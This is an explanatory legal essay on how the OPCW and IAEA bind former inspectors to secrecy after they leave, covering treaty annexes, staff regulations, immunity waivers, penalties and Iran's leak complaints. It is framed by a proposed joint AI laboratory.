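# Secrecy duties of international organisation staff after they leave, and whether they could bind researchers returning home from a joint AI laboratory

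## What does a former official of an international organisation still owe it?

Staff of international organisations learn things that their employer has promised to keep secret, and its rules require them to keep those secrets after they leave. This obligation, called a post-service duty here, matters most at two inspectorates. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Former officials often go home to a state with an interest in what they saw. The same would be true at a joint AI laboratory, a proposed institution in which several states would develop advanced AI with staff from all of them.

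The staff of these organisations are international civil servants. *Status, basic rights and duties of United Nations staff members* (United Nations, 2016) describes their responsibilities as "not national but exclusively international". Each new UN employee signs a declaration promising to be loyal and discreet, and not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, member states undertake in turn not to try to influence the staff in their work. Staff keep their nationality, however, and the Charter calls for the Secretary-General to recruit from as wide a geographical area as possible. An organisation that recruits this way will employ citizens of states that distrust one another.

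This arrangement is uncomfortable for a state that opens its plants to inspection. Chemical inspectors visit civil factories as well as military sites, and a factory may run a process that its competitors would pay to know. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización* (2015), an article on the OPCW's legal immunities, links the complexity of those immunities to the intrusiveness of inspection and the difficulties it causes for states. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the convention, contains several precautions. Information counts as confidential if the inspected state designates it so. The state may also point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors may not record what they come across by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. The organisation must give a state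 at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory.

Even with these precautions, inspectors remember what they learned. A production method is still as valuable to a competitor just after an inspector's contract ends, so a promise of secrecy that ended with the job would leave the state unprotected once the inspector moved to another employer.

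### The four layers of the duty

A former official's duty of secrecy can come from a treaty, staff regulations, an individual secrecy agreement and national criminal law. Not every former official is bound by all four.

The OPCW's member states wrote the duty into the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. Under its confidentiality annex, the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff may not disclose confidential information to unauthorised persons "even after termination of their functions". The annex is as binding as the convention's articles, as the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains, so the secretariat cannot weaken the rule by rewriting its own manuals. But because the parties to the convention are states, some further instrument has to bind each inspector personally.

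International organisations usually impose secrecy duties through their staff regulations. A person who accepts a UN letter of appointment also accepts the UN's staff regulations. Regulation 1.2(i) forbids staff to communicate to "any Government, entity, person or any other source" information that they know through their official position and that they know, or ought to know, has not been made public. Staff may disclose such information in the normal course of their duties or when the Secretary-General authorises it. The obligation continues after separation from service, and it covers unpublished information even if nobody marked it confidential.

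The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which advises on employment conditions across the UN system, drew up the broader *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* that underlie the regulations of individual organisations. After setting out the duties of discretion, paragraph 47 adds: "These obligations do not cease upon separation from service." The UN General Assembly approved the current version with effect from 1 January 2026, as Wadzanai Garwe (2026), president of the staff federation FICSA, reported in *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System*. The review that led to it covered the responsibilities of departing staff, among other subjects, according to UN Today's *What the ICSC standards of conduct mean for you*. The Standards require each organisation to put them into effect through its own rules, so a former official's exact duties depend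 on the regulations of the particular employer.

A secrecy agreement is a narrower undertaking that an individual staff member signs with the organisation. OPCW staff must each sign one covering their employment and the five years after it. Such an agreement can spell out what a general regulation leaves vague, and the person who signed it will find it hard to claim later that nobody had explained the rule.

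International organisations of this kind cannot imprison anyone, but a state can make disclosure an offence and try the offender in its own courts. Australia's chemical weapons statute, in the text published by the Australian Government (2014), has a section titled "Secrecy" near its provisions on OPCW inspectors and their immunities. How far such an offence extends to a former official, and to one who has since crossed a border, depends on how each country drafts its law.

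### What changes on the last day of service

Until that day the organisation has the ordinary powers of an employer. It can reprimand, demote or dismiss. Afterwards there is no post to take away, and the official UN guidance shows how little remains. The commentary on regulation 1.2(i) mentions a single consequence for a former staff member who ignores the rule: the organisation could put a note in the person's file to prevent re-employment. That is a deterrent only for someone who hopes to come back. (The commentary is guidance and has no force as law, so it does not rule out other measures. But it is the place where one would expect the UN to list them.)

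Former officials also lose the exemptions from national law that they had while serving. International staff are always subject to national law, and under the UN regulations immunity does not excuse them from obeying local law or paying private debts. However, the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (United Nations, 1946) exempts officials from tax on their UN salaries and from national service obligations. Once they leave, the home state, meaning the state of nationality to which they return, can tax, conscript or employ them like any other citizen. The ban on taking instructions from a government ends too, because Article 100 applies to staff "in the performance of their duties". The duty of discretion therefore lasts longer than the duty of independence, and a former inspector may properly take orders from a ministry at home while still owing the organisation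 silence about what he or she learned.

Former officials do keep one protection, functional immunity, which shields them from national courts for acts done in an official capacity. It continues after service because it attaches to the act rather than the job. The 1946 convention gives officials immunity for their words and for "all acts performed by them in their official capacity". It expressly continues the immunity of outside experts on UN missions after the mission ends, but has no such provision for officials. Courts have nonetheless reached the same result for officials. In *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against the UN and several of its former officials, including former Secretary-General Kofi Annan. According to the case summary in *International organizations (immunities of)*, the trial judge had concluded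 that the individual defendants had the same functional immunity as former diplomats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves less to interpretation for its inspectors. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the U.S. government's edition, gives them immunities modelled on those of diplomats during an inspection. After they leave the inspected country, they keep these immunities only for "acts previously performed in the exercise of their official functions".

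The organisation can waive this protection, which allows a national court to proceed. The individual has no say in the decision, because immunity exists for the organisation's benefit. The UN Secretary-General has both a right and a duty to waive immunity when it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The OPCW's Director-General "may" waive immunity on similar grounds, and must do so expressly. National law then has to take account of the waiver. The British statute, as the UK Government publishes it, provides for a notice from the Secretary of State when the OPCW has waived an inspector's immunity.

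Waiver of immunity plays a limited role in enforcing secrecy. When a former official gives an interview or briefs a ministry two years after leaving, there is normally no immunity to waive, because the person no longer has official functions and the disclosure is not an official act. A national court can hear the case if it has jurisdiction and national law contains a suitable offence. A leak during service is more difficult, such as a file sent home in the last week of a contract. The official is unlikely to have had authority to send it, and it is doubtful that sending it was an official act. But under the UN regulations, only the Secretary-General may decide whether immunity exists in a given case, so a prosecutor would probably have to ask first.

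Immunity also protects the organisations themselves, so national courts are largely closed to staff who think their employer has wronged them. In *Broadbent v. Organization of American States* (1980), a US federal appeals court dismissed a suit by former employees of that organisation. According to the United Nations summary of the decision, the organisation had its own grievance procedure. Because of immunity, many international organisations submit to an administrative tribunal, a court that hears disputes between an organisation and its present or former staff. The 1946 convention obliges the UN to provide appropriate means of settling disputes that immunity would otherwise keep out of court.

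The UN has two administrative tribunals, the Dispute Tribunal and the Appeals Tribunal. Both have repeatedly held, according to the UN commentary, that the Secretary-General must judge staff conduct reasonably, without improper motives and with due process. A former official whom the organisation punishes for a leak may therefore be able to contest the punishment before a tribunal. Administrative tribunals are much less useful to the organisation, because they review decisions about staff. They do not try people for crimes, and they cannot undo a former official's disclosure to a ministry.

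### Publishing, passing on and using

A former official who remembers confidential information could publish it, pass it privately to a government, or use it in new work without telling anyone. Most discussion of secrecy concerns publication, but the other two may matter more to states that share technology.

The usual wording of secrecy duties clearly covers publication. Writing an article or speaking to a journalist communicates the information, which UN regulation 1.2(i) forbids unless the Secretary-General agrees or the information is already public.

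The regulations cover passing information to a government just as plainly. An earlier edition of the United Nations text barred communication "to any person". The current one names governments first and makes no exception for the official's own. Nor can a former official justify disclosure by claiming to be a useful channel between the organisation and a government. Under the ICSC Standards, even serving staff have no authority to act as liaison agents with their governments unless the head of the organisation asks them to, and secretariats and member states have their own established ways of exchanging information. The Standards also discourage staff from taking extra payments from a government in connection with their assignment, even after it has ended. Breaches are hard to detect, however, because a conversation in a ministry, unlike a published article, leaves the organisation with nothing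 to investigate unless someone discloses it.

The wording is uncertain on whether former officials may use what they know. Regulation 1.2(i) restricts communicating information, and a person who uses information without disclosing it has not communicated it. Regulation 1.2(g) forbids staff to use knowledge from their official functions for private gain, but unlike 1.2(i), it has no sentence extending the duty beyond separation. The earlier edition covered communication and use "to private advantage" in one regulation, and its closing sentence continued both duties after service. The official commentary narrows the gap somewhat by interpreting 1.2(i) as a bar on using official information for private purposes, but the commentary is not law.

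The Standards go further than the regulations by covering use as well as disclosure after service, but in softer language. Former staff "must not" divulge confidential information and "should not" use unpublished information to personal advantage. A separate paragraph on life after employment warns against taking "improper advantage" of a former position, including by unauthorised use of confidential information. Both passages are aimed at people who profit, so they fit an official who trades on inside knowledge or sells it to a contractor much better than one who returns to an ordinary job in the same field.

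A chemist might inspect plants for six years and then join a state-owned manufacturer at home. She brings no documents and repeats no confidential figures, but when her new team designs a reactor, she advises against two layouts she saw fail abroad. One could argue that her salary is a personal advantage or that her advice communicates what she saw, or equally that she is exercising professional judgement, which she could not leave behind. On the most natural reading of the UN regulation, she is in breach if she tells her colleagues about the foreign plants, but probably not if she keeps her reasons to herself.

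## How does the OPCW bind its inspectors after they leave?

Under regulation 1.6 of the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, staff may not "at any time" use unpublished official information to private advantage. The chemist who steers her new colleagues away from two reactor layouts would have a weaker defence if she had inspected the foreign plants for the OPCW, because she could not argue that the ban ended with her contract. Whether her salary counts as a private advantage would still be open. The Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention ranks above the regulation, and a separate policy of more than 60 pages governs classification, handling and the response to leaks.

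### The seven-year limit

Secrecy after service matters a good deal at the OPCW because its rules limit how long inspectors can stay. It describes itself as a non-career organisation and grants no permanent contracts. Under staff regulation 4.4, a first contract does not normally exceed three years, and total service is limited to seven. The Director-General may exempt linguists and locally recruited support staff, and the Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member state, may authorise exceptions for other categories. Inspectors have no standing exemption. If no inspector stays longer than seven years, at least one in seven must leave each year on average.

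Member states have worried about losing so much experience. One decision acknowledged that the tenure policy might limit what the secretariat can deliver (OPCW, 2023), and a Conference decision the next year recalled the need to keep expertise in verification (OPCW, 2024). In March 2025 the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees the secretariat, adopted an amendment to allow rehiring "on an exceptional basis" (OPCW, 2025). All three decisions restated the seven-year limit, so experienced staff continue to leave.

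The terms of employment also encourage inspectors to return home. The OPCW pays for home leave every two years and offers an education grant for schooling that will help a child settle back into the home country. Its repatriation grant goes only to people who move out of the Netherlands, the host state, so leavers have a financial reason to move beyond the reach of Dutch courts. But the OPCW appoints only citizens of member states, so an inspector's home country has normally accepted the convention's duty to cooperate in investigating leaks.

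### Five years or for life?

Paragraph 7 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex forbids both current and former staff to disclose confidential information. It also forbids staff to give anyone outside the secretariat any information, confidential or not, that they have through activities relating to a member state. This wider ban does not mention former staff, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a retired inspector who describes an uneventful visit to an unclassified site.

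Regulation 1.6 removes most of that doubt. Like its UN counterpart, it forbids staff, including former staff, to communicate unpublished official information without authorisation. They also may not "at any time" publish anything based on such information without the Director-General's written approval. None of these bans has an end date.

The secrecy agreements that paragraph 9 of the annex requires expire five years after employment ends. *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), a chapter in the OPCW's published collection of legal texts, reproduces the standard form of the agreement with the same five-year period, so inspectors do not negotiate the length individually.

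A former inspector who left six years ago could argue that the drafters would not have set a five-year term if staff owed secrecy for life. On that view, the specific rule about individuals overrides the general one, and the duty ends when the agreement does.

The text does not support this well. Paragraph 9 limits the period the agreement covers, but paragraph 7, which states the duty itself, sets no time limit. A duty that stops after five years also fits badly with the OPCW's classification system. When a state gives the OPCW confidential information without saying how long it should stay classified, the OPCW treats the period as unlimited. It would be odd if a plant's process diagram stayed classified indefinitely while the people who had studied it became free to describe it. The better reading is that the treaty duty exists alongside the agreement and continues after the agreement expires.

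The signed agreement does lapse after five years, though, and this matters mainly in court. The Director-General should review the agreement for possible use in legal action when considering whether to lift a person's immunity. The organisation also takes a breach of the agreement into account when it assesses how serious a leak was. Once the agreement has expired, a lawyer loses the simplest evidence, a signed and specific promise that was still in force on the day of the leak. The lawyer would have to rely on regulation 1.6, which the former inspector did accept personally, because all staff members must state on taking up an appointment that they know and accept the staff regulations. But the lawyer would have to persuade a judge that a general employment regulation still binds someone who left the job years earlier.

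The periods are short compared with a working life. An inspector who joins at 35 and serves the full term leaves at 42. Her agreement expires when she is 47, which is 18 years before the OPCW's normal retirement age of 65.

### What the duty covers

The details are in the Policy on Confidentiality, which the Conference adopted in 1997. The OPCW (2017) published a revised text after member states approved further changes that November. Since then, the OPCW has changed its employment rules on rehiring and pensions, and both changes affect what it can do to a former inspector.

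The Policy's definition of information covers memory, which is all that most inspectors carry home. Information is any knowledge, true or false, "regardless of its physical or intangible character", including what an individual perceives or retains. The definition also covers clothes and personal belongings, which can pick up traces of chemicals, and an inspector may have to change clothes before or after part of a visit.

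The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do.

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice to the convention's effectiveness, or to the interests of a state, a company or a citizen | Routine confidential letters between a state and the secretariat |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage to those interests | Unpublished technical information about a production process |
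| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy | A process flow diagram that inspectors see on site |

The state that supplies the information chooses its classification level. If an inspector comes across sensitive information that nobody has classified, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise. This applies especially to information unrelated to chemical weapons, which inspectors may not pass on, even to colleagues on the same team.

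These precautions work well for documents, but less well for what inspectors remember. In most inspections, the plant may keep its most sensitive papers on site and show them to the team only during the visit, so the secretariat in The Hague holds no copy. After the inspectors who read the papers leave the OPCW, the plant can rely only on them to keep the contents secret.

A former inspector also cannot assume that information loses its protection with age. The OPCW may not lower or remove the classification of a state's information without that state's written consent. It needs separate approval to release declassified information, and it may release even unclassified information only through set procedures.

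Under the Policy, a breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to an individual, a government or a private body, regardless of intent or outcome. A former inspector who briefs her own foreign ministry commits a breach even if she does so out of concern for the convention. The Policy also has a lesser category, a violation of the obligation to protect information, which covers ignoring the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody ever sees the material.

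The wording on silent use is looser. A breach "can also be associated with" misuse of information for personal advantage, or to benefit or damage a third party. Mentioning third parties helps the OPCW against the chemist at the state-owned manufacturer, since her advice benefits her employer even if she gains nothing beyond her salary. But "associated with" is ambiguous. It could mean that misuse is itself a breach or, as the chemist's lawyer would argue, only that misuse often accompanies a disclosure and makes it worse.

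The 2017 text also counts consultants and other contracted personnel as "staff members". The same passage in OPCW (2006) mentions only staff. On its face, the Policy now covers a laboratory consultant who worked at the OPCW for four months as well as an inspector who stayed for seven years.

### From a suspicion to a report

The Director-General must open an investigation when specific facts support a reasonable belief that someone has violated a duty to protect confidential information, or when a member state alleges a breach. The state should make the allegation in writing and, if it can, identify the information, the time and place of the leak, and the damage it fears.

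The Director-General directs the investigation personally, although a senior official may do the detailed work. A preliminary review first establishes whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. Without one, the Director-General can close the matter. If there is one and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council that an investigation is under way.

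Investigators can then examine the OPCW's own records, take material from states, interview staff in confidence and consult companies that a state nominates. The records may be useful because the secretariat logs each time a staff member consults a physical medium holding confidential information, and keeps a register of staff who regularly see information about each state. These records can show which files a person opened, but not what an inspector noticed at a plant or said in a ministry years later.

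The investigation therefore depends on people being willing to talk. States and secretariat staff must cooperate, and staff must supply relevant facts. The provision that imposes these duties does not mention former staff, and the Policy forbids investigators from coercing anyone, so a former inspector can ignore the OPCW's letters.

The OPCW also has less power to take interim action against former staff than against serving staff. Once there is a prima facie case against a serving official, it can take away duties, withhold pay, block access to information or suspend the person. It has no similar power over someone who has left. If the evidence points to a private person within a member state's jurisdiction, the Director-General may consult that state and ask for its support, with the Executive Council's approval if necessary. To stop a former inspector who has given one newspaper interview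 from giving another, the OPCW would therefore have to ask for help from the government of the country where he lives.

The Director-General then writes a report in two versions. The full version is confidential and goes to those directly involved, including any accused staff member and any state that complained. The other leaves out the confidential details, and any member state may ask for it. If the finding is that a breach occurred, the report should assess how serious it was, looking at:

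- whether the person acted deliberately, accidentally or negligently;
- whether the person broke the Policy or a specific undertaking, such as a secrecy agreement;
- the actual or potential damage;
- any private advantage that someone gained.

If the investigation finds no breach, the report should include a statement clearing the accused staff member or state. An investigation that lasts more than three months calls for an interim progress report, which goes to everyone who will receive the full report except the people under investigation.

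### What the OPCW can do to a former inspector

After a finding of breach, the OPCW can tighten its procedures, take the matter up with a state that seems responsible, or seek proceedings in a national court. Its own penalties for former officials are much more limited. The Director-General may issue a written censure, bar the person from future employment at the OPCW, and take away financial or other entitlements. These measures can be combined, and the Policy sets no deadline for imposing them. The OPCW has since punished two former inspectors from its investigation at Douma, in Syria.

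A serving official risks far more than a former one, because the Director-General can summarily dismiss staff for serious misconduct, which includes a serious breach of the Policy.

The three penalties deter some former inspectors more than others. A censure may hurt someone who hopes to work for another international organisation, but it will matter little to an inspector whose new employer is the ministry that received the information. The bar on re-employment used to have almost no effect on inspectors who had served the full seven years, since they were unlikely to return anyway. The 2025 decision on rehiring makes it a slightly stronger deterrent, at least for experts the secretariat might want back.

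Losing money sounds more serious, and the Policy gives the example of the OPCW's Provident Fund, a savings scheme into which both the staff member and the secretariat pay. From 1 January 2025 the fund continues only for existing participants whom the new rules exclude from the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund, and the OPCW will dissolve it once it has dealt with them. Members of the UN fund can appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal against decisions made on behalf of that fund's own board. This suggests that the OPCW could not cancel a UN pension on its own authority, although it may have other entitlements to withhold.

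The financial penalty also weakens over time. A former official has two years to claim the repatriation grant, so an unpaid grant could give the OPCW some leverage during that period. If a leak occurs in the fourth or fifth year, the organisation may already have paid everything it owed.

Former staff also have fewer procedural protections than serving staff, because the Director-General need not consult a Joint Disciplinary Committee before punishing them. Ordinarily, the Director-General must ask for the committee's advice before punishing an official. The committee has a chairperson chosen from a list drawn up by a joint advisory board, one member appointed by the Director-General and one elected by the staff. Even an official dismissed summarily, without the committee's advice, can ask it to review the decision within two months.

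There is some case for leaving out the committee, since it exists to advise on employment discipline and censuring someone who has already left requires less procedure than dismissing an employee. But this argument is weak when the penalty is the loss of years of savings. The Director-General who investigated the leak also decides the penalty, and no elected colleague takes part.

The Policy expressly mentions review or appeal for the discipline of serving staff and for decisions to waive immunity, but not in its passage on former staff. The staff regulations let "staff members" appeal to an internal Appeals Council and then to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff cases for the OPCW. A former official has to show that this right survives departure.

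### Lifting immunity

The OPCW needs a national court to impose any penalty heavier than the loss of an entitlement. Where a former official still has immunity for acts done during service, the Director-General may waive it only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and the investigation established individual responsibility. These conditions are stricter than those for a censure. The Director-General should also hold confidential consultations about which country's courts could take the case.

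Unlike the rest of the procedure, waiver of immunity requires damage. A disclosure is a breach whatever its consequences, so a former inspector whose leak harmed nobody can be censured but should keep his immunity. The damage requirement may also be hard to meet in the cases that worry companies most. If a competitor quietly improves its own process, the victim may be unable to prove where the improvement came from.

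A waiver of immunity allows a court to hear a case, but it does not make the breach a crime. The Policy calls on states to take whatever legal measures they need for proceedings to go ahead, but leaves each state to decide, case by case, whether its jurisdiction applies.

The *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), from the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, recognised this weakness while the Policy was still a draft. It listed three questions that still needed detailed study: what national courts could do after a waiver, how national law should apply more generally to people who breach confidentiality, and who should compensate the victims. The report stressed the importance of "credible and reliable sanctions" for serious breaches, but the group sent the draft forward with all three questions open. The 2017 text still provides only that the Conference "may also consider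 proposals" for a consistent response to serious breaches by staff.

### Who pays, and who settles the dispute

A company that loses a trade secret through a leak cannot recover the loss from the OPCW. Under paragraph 22 of the annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by secretariat staff. The annex gives no reason, but a likely one is that member states fund the OPCW, so a large award to one state's chemical firm would come out of the other states' contributions. States might also have been reluctant to cover losses caused by inspectors they had not chosen.

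The effect is that the victim bears the loss unless it can recover something from the individual or from a state. The 1995 drafters discussed compensation, but nobody put forward a proposal. The Policy leaves the subject to separate arrangements between states and the organisation. (Paragraph 22 refers only to members of the secretariat, so one could ask whether it covers a leak by somebody who has already left. It would be surprising if the OPCW were immune from claims over its serving staff but liable for people it no longer controls.)

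Under paragraph 23, disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. The Conference appoints its 20 members, four from each of five regions, from the states' nominees. They serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other office in the organisation. A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask for the Commission to convene, as can the Director-General if an investigation has stalled.

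A returned inspector could create a difficult case for the Commission. States must protect the information that the OPCW gives them in confidence, and a state that passes such information to unauthorised recipients may be responsible for a breach. But a ministry that questions its own citizen after her contract ends gets the information from her, not from the OPCW. The home state and the OPCW could easily disagree about whether the state is responsible when it merely listens.

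The Commission first tries mediation and can form a committee for this with one member from each region. If the parties settle, it certifies the outcome. Otherwise, it writes a report on the facts and recommends what to do next. It decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by two-thirds of all its members (14 of the 20). Every year it must report to the Conference how many disputes it has resolved by mediation or arbitration and, as far as confidentiality allows, their outcomes.

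The Commission's recommendations do not bind anyone, because the member states made consent a condition for a binding decision. The Commission may arbitrate between two states in dispute if they agree to this when they refer their case. The Policy does not provide for arbitration between a state and the OPCW itself. If the organisation accuses a home state of exploiting what a former inspector knows, the Commission can mediate, report and refer the matter to the Conference, but it cannot order the state to stop.

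## How does the IAEA bind its inspectors after they leave?

Nuclear inspectors owe the IAEA secrecy for life under a single sentence in its staff regulations, which are part of their terms of employment. The duty does not come from a treaty. The agency's Statute and model inspection agreements protect confidential information, but their secrecy clauses do not mention former staff.

### What the treaty texts cover

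*The International Atomic Energy Agency* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) reproduces the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, which has been in force since 1957. Article VII.F forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. Article VII counts guards as staff, so the ban covers them as well as scientists. The article also leaves the conditions of employment to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency.

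Whether the Statute covers former officials depends on how Article VII.F is read. Its rule against taking instructions from outsiders applies to officials "in the performance of their duties". The ban on disclosure comes in the next sentence, which does not repeat those words, so it can be read as lasting after officials leave.

Iran weakened that reading in February 2021, when its ambassador wrote to the Director General to complain about leaks. The agency circulated the letter as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2021). The letter quotes Article VII.F in a shortened form, in which the opening words seem to govern the ban on disclosure. That would limit the ban to serving staff. The letter also quotes an early resolution of the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, that does join the opening words to the ban. The Statute alone is therefore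 a weak basis for a claim against someone who has left.

*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) collects three further documents that govern inspections. The oldest, INFCIRC/66, dates from 1965 and deals with particular plants and materials under inspection. Paragraph 13 forbids any "member of the Agency's staff" to disclose secrets learned through safeguards, the agency's term for its checks on nuclear material. Staff may share them only with the Director General and colleagues he authorises. The paragraph applies to individual staff members but does not cover them after they leave. It has legal force only where a state's agreement with the IAEA incorporates it.

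INFCIRC/153, published in 1972, is the model for agreements covering all the nuclear material in a country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information and bars it from passing on what it learns, except for specific information that the Board or its own staff need. These duties fall on the agency rather than on individual inspectors. If a former inspector talks to a newspaper on his own initiative, the inspected state can argue that the agency took too few precautions. It would find it harder to argue that the agency itself had published anything, and the paragraph gives it no claim against the inspector.

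The Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, gives inspectors wider access. At the end of 2025, such protocols were in force for 144 states and for Euratom, the European nuclear community. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, including provisions on staff employment conditions and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Of all these texts, Article 15 comes closest to imposing a duty that lasts after staff leave, since conditions of employment can include promises that continue after the job ends. But it leaves the content of those conditions to the Board.

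The inspection agreements do more to limit what an inspector learns in the first place. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and if a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, the agency must be prepared to study the design on the state's premises. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can use "managed access" to shield commercial secrets or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The inspectors must still see enough to give credible assurance that the state is hiding no nuclear material or activity.

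The IAEA also needs a state's consent before it designates an inspector for that state. The state can therefore reject a candidate from a country it distrusts, before that person has seen any sensitive information.

### A duty with no end date

Staff regulation 1.06 in *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (IAEA, 1975) bans staff from communicating unpublished official information, using it for private advantage, or publishing anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. The OPCW's regulation 1.6 imposes the same bans. The IAEA regulation continues to apply after staff leave: "These obligations shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat."

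The rule, regulation 1.06, dates from the agency's founding. The 1975 edition of the staff regulations footnotes each provision that the Board had amended since 1957, and 1.06 has no footnote. The Board revised all the regulations in 2002 and dropped the word "provisional" from their title, but the French edition, *Statut du personnel de l'Agence* (IAEA, 2002), still extends the obligations beyond the end of service.

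IAEA staff, like those at the UN and the OPCW, accept the regulations when they take up an appointment, so the duty binds each person individually. It also binds the Director General, because the 1975 definition of "members of the Secretariat" includes the head of the agency. A former Director General needs his successor's approval to disclose information, although he could authorise his own disclosures while in office.

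The same definition covered only people with full-time duties whose contracts said that the regulations applied to them. A consultant hired by the agency for a single task would therefore have had no duty under regulation 1.06 unless the contract said so. The OPCW's 2017 Policy on Confidentiality closes this gap by counting consultants as staff.

Regulation 1.06 is also as weak as the UN's rules at stopping former staff from using confidential information without disclosing it, because it bans use only for private advantage. Suppose a former inspector joins his home state's programme to enrich uranium, the process that makes it usable in reactors and, taken further, in bombs. If he tells no one about the foreign plants he saw but uses what he learned there to make better choices, the main beneficiary is his government.

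According to Iran's letter, which the IAEA circulated, departing staff must also give an undertaking. They affirm that they hold no confidential documents or other material from the Department of Safeguards, and promise never to communicate confidential information learned through their work or use it for private advantage or publication. The letter only paraphrases the undertaking, and Iran was writing as a complainant. The letter's account fits regulation 1.06, though the regulation is broader because it covers all unpublished information.

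If Iran's description is right, the IAEA's undertaking begins when an inspector leaves and has no expiry date, whereas an OPCW inspector's secrecy agreement expires five years after he leaves. A lawyer acting against someone who leaked information ten years after leaving the IAEA could therefore produce a signed promise that was still in force. The inspector's promise that he has kept no documents could also be useful, since a file found later at his home would show that it was false.

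Staff at the two inspectorates also leave at different ages. Under the 2002 regulations, IAEA staff receive renewable contracts of up to five years, and the article on appointments sets no maximum for total service. Normal retirement was at 62, or 60 for those who joined before 1990. An inspector who joined at 35 could stay for 27 years, almost four times the OPCW's limit. She would leave with much more knowledge but fewer working years in which to use it.

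### What the agency can do to a former inspector

The duty of secrecy continues after staff leave, but the power to punish a breach appears to end with their contracts. Regulation 11.01 of the 1975 text allows the Director General to discipline "staff members" for unsatisfactory conduct and to dismiss them summarily for serious misconduct, but it does not mention former staff. The 2002 edition still dealt with discipline in a single article. The Director General also issues more detailed staff rules, which could add a measure such as a bar on re-employment.

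The agency has some financial leverage over staff until they leave. Under the 1975 regulations, a summarily dismissed official lost the repatriation grant, which after 12 years abroad was 14 weeks' salary, or 28 weeks' for someone with a spouse or dependent child. But those regulations gave the agency no power to reclaim a grant once it was paid. Eligible staff belonged to the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund, so the agency probably could not take away their pensions either.

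The IAEA can waive immunity more easily than the OPCW can. Under regulation 1.10, the Director General decides whether to waive it and consults the Board where appropriate. Unlike the OPCW's Policy, the regulation does not require proof that the breach was serious or caused damage.

The procedure for investigating leaks dates from 1997, the year the OPCW adopted its own Policy. According to Iran's letter, the Board endorsed a regime for confidential safeguards information that March (GOV/2897). An expert group met in November to discuss a supplement, which the Board then adopted as GOV/2959. The committee drafting the Model Additional Protocol had assumed the regime would be in place by the time states adopted the protocol.

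According to Iran's summary of these two papers, a state can ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. The papers also confirm that former staff remain bound by their duty of secrecy. The letter does not describe how the agency would investigate a former staff member. It asks for a mechanism to deal with complaints about current and former staff, so at the least Iran did not regard the existing procedure as adequate.

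| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the post-service duty | Treaty annex, staff regulations and secrecy agreement | Staff regulations and, by Iran's account, an undertaking on departure |
| Duration | No end date, but the secrecy agreement expires after five years | No end date |
| Breach procedure | Set out step by step in a published Policy | Required by the Additional Protocol; the regime is in two Board papers from 1997 |
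| Penalties for former staff | Censure, bar on re-employment, loss of entitlements | None named in the 1975 staff regulations |
| Dispute body | Confidentiality Commission | No equivalent when Iran proposed one in 2021 |

The IAEA's secrecy duty is clearer than the OPCW's, because a former inspector cannot argue that it ended after five years. The OPCW is better equipped to act on a breach, and its duty is harder to remove because it is part of a treaty, while the IAEA's Board can amend the staff regulations itself. In practice the Board has little freedom to drop the rule, because Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a stringent regime. The agency could hardly claim to do so if it released former inspectors from secrecy.

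### Iran's complaints about leaks

Since at least September 2005, Iran has accused the agency of failing to protect its secrets. It complained then that Western media obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board had met to discuss them. It also asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on nuclear facilities. The 2021 letter repeated these complaints and added others.

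Three of the letter's four areas of concern are about reports rather than people. Iran objected that the Director General's reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and described how facilities were built and run. It argued that the agency could publish only summaries, and only with Iran's agreement. It also objected that reports appeared early in the press, and blamed either member states or GovAtom, the website the agency uses to distribute documents to governments. By Iran's count, GovAtom had more than 1,000 users, some of whom had left their diplomatic missions but still had working accounts. If so, many people outside the secretariat could have passed a report to a journalist, so its appearance in a newspaper is poor evidence that an inspector leaked it.

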